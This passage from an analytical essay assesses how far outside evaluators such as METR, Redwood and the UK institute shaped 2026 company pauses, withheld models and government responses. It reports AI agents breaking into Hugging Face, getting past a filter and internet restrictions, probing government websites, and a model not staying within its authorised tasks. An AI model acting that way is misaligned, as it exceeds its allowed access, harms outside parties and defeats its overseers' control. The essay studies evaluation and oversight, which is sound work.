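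Anthropic probably did not learn much from METR's main estimate. The data were Anthropic's own, and thezvi notes that its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders learned more, and informing them is roughly how METR hopes to reduce risk. thezvi reports that many people came to expect faster progress after reading METR's report, and that METR's own team had not expected such a large acceleration.

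However, outsiders have to take a lot on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had redacted nothing from the October review, which was based on a single document. Better access gave METR a firmer basis for its conclusions, but it could publish much less of the evidence. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason to redact, but an official who wanted to justify an unpopular rule would need the full report, and thezvi suggests that Congress should demand it.

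The report may also have helped Anthropic's business. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors may be pleased to hear from an independent source that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, even if the same news alarms regulators. McCandlish says the work began earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress, so the timing is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted the report as advertising.

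McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its safety policy and new measures on safety and security. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei later published a second essay on pacing the frontier that listed steps Anthropic had taken on its own towards the legislation he wants. We can't credit METR with any of these measures without knowing whether Anthropic had planned them before November. If it had, METR may only have affected when it took them.

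### Pauses and withheld models

Critics of voluntary testing claim that no external evaluation has ever blocked or delayed a model. Alfour similarly knew of none that had forced a company to act. The critics' claim can now be checked against the several models and training runs that companies held back during 2026.

| Decision in 2026 | Main reason, on the public account | What outside evaluators contributed |
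|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos | Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release | The UK institute assessed the model and published a warning |
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | The attack on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood were studying the attack and OpenAI's monitoring |
| OpenAI pauses more training in September | Its agents got round internet restrictions | No known role |
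| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests | The UK institute had found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, as Axios reported. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. METR and Redwood finished testing OpenAI's monitoring system on 11 August and published their findings on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. OpenAI had reason enough to stop because its own agents had just broken into another company, though it may well have considered what METR and Redwood told it when deciding how long to wait.

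On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Neither OpenAI nor the Associated Press attributed the pause to an outside evaluation.

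GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, is a harder case to judge. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved it after internal tests because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, and ITPro gives the same reason. The UK institute had found similar behaviour in its pre-release tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI still released that model, though it may not have had the result in time. The result may have prompted OpenAI to look for the same fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. If so, an outside finding helped block a release, even though the decisive test was internal. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so the decision permanently kept one version from the public but delayed the series only briefly.

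In 2025, Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. This case comes closest to being a counterexample to the critics' view, but Anthropic was still developing the model and might never have released that version.

The critics' claim therefore holds only in its narrow form. Companies do delay models for safety, but in none of these cases has a company publicly attributed the delay to an outside evaluation. This is weak evidence that evaluators had no influence, since companies have little reason to disclose that outsiders made them stop. It is better evidence that a company's own incidents and tests are enough to make it stop, at least after something has gone badly wrong in public. Evaluators would matter most when a company has not noticed a problem itself, and these cases provide little evidence about that situation.

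Anthropic also dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, under which findings could have led to a pause. The change came in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a list of criticisms reproduced by thezvi, Nathan Calvin says Anthropic abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He adds that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken, including its delay of Mythos.

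Amodei's example shows that Anthropic can still hold a model back, but the company chose that delay itself. Under the old pledge, an outsider could have pointed to a finding and asked why the company had not stopped. When METR reported in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, the company's plan called for better security and monitoring. The old pledge would also have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were adequate or pause. Anthropic's concern that a less careful rival would overtake it is fair, but the change means the company now has to do less in response to the same finding.

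### Governments

American politicians responded quickly to the Hugging Face attack, mostly before METR had reported on it. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, six members of the House from both parties proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits, according to a news report carried by Representative Lieu's office. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI at the end of July about how strictly it secured and monitored its test environments. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, but it followed OpenAI's internal inquiry, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. All of these responses would probably have happened without METR.

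METR's report had more effect on what politicians asked next. In a letter of 9 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for METR's and Redwood's work, and accused the company of taking steps to limit independent accountability. Two weeks earlier, METR had published the limits of its inquiry, including that investigators could not run one of the models involved. Publishing such limits is useful for an evaluator that cannot compel a company to answer, because someone with more power, such as a senator, can then ask the company about them.

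OpenAI used the same report in its own defence. Representative Greg Casar had asked it for logs of the incidents. According to a follow-up letter from his office, OpenAI's reply of 31 August instead pointed him to several documents, including METR's and Redwood's assessments. He called the reply insufficient. OpenAI's decision to cite the assessments was reasonable, since they contained far more than a press release would. But their agreed scope left out important questions, such as the incidents' causes in training, and a company that answers Congress with such a report addresses only the questions it had already agreed to let outsiders study.

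Chris Painter's written testimony to the Senate on 30 September presented METR's analysis and discussed how to anticipate future incidents, for an audience that can change the law. Six companies had signed the White House accord the day before, and the House audit bill was already two months old, so the testimony cannot have led to either. A later amendment requiring the kind of root-cause investigation METR proposes would be much better evidence of influence than the hearing itself.

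California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. METR's inquiry covered only one of the 80, so the state must have found most of its list elsewhere. METR's account could still matter in court, because it describes what the agents did and wrote at the time, and the investigators did not work for OpenAI. Evaluators may have had less influence on the lawsuit than it had on them, since OpenAI announced its agreements with the four embedded assessors soon afterwards, and ITPro describes the company as acting under political pressure.

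Burnham's response to the UK institute's letter is the clearest example of a government using its evaluators' work. He had also just spoken to the heads of two AI companies, and the letter relied heavily on company figures, so he might have become concerned without it. The institute added its own judgment, from advisers with no product to sell, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. No law has followed yet, and even the Illinois audit law doesn't specify a test result that would require a company to stop a release.

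### What companies would have to publish

Outsiders could judge evaluators' influence much better if companies published a record of each finding and what they did about it. Each entry would give the date the company received the finding, how serious the evaluator considered it, whether staff already knew of the problem, who decided how to respond and what changed. The record would also have to include findings the company rejected. For a dangerous flaw, the company could delay publishing the entry until it had fixed the flaw and the evaluator had confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

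Knowing which flaws a company had already found would prevent some large errors in estimating evaluators' influence. Suppose evaluators report 40 flaws in a year, 20 of which were already on the company's own list, and the company repairs 18 of those and 12 of the others. If it normally repairs half of the flaws on its list within a year, it would have repaired about 10 of the 20 without any outside report. The evaluators would then deserve credit for about 8 of the repairs from the list and all 12 of the others, assuming the company would not have found those other flaws itself. Crediting them with all 30 repairs would overstate their influence, while counting only the 12 new flaws would understate it.

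Decisions about releases and training need a different record, because they are few and each has several causes. Before an evaluation, the company could write down its planned release date and what it would do after each main result. Afterwards it would publish what it did and explain any difference. If OpenAI had recorded its plans for GPT-6.1 Astra before and after it saw the UK institute's results on GPT-6 Astra, outsiders could tell whether those results had affected its plans. Anthropic could state which security and monitoring measures it had scheduled before 5 November, and which it added or brought forward because of METR. It could also say who decides whether the company has crossed a threshold when METR thinks it plausibly has and the company's own staff think it has not.

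A company that had ignored serious findings would be reluctant to publish any of this, but evaluators could start without its cooperation by publishing their own records. METR has already published the dates on which it sent Anthropic its objections and the changes it expected in return. METR, Apollo and the institute could each list how many recommendations they had made, how many the company had accepted and how many had gone unanswered for more than 90 days. These counts would reveal no trade secrets and would give companies a reason to answer.
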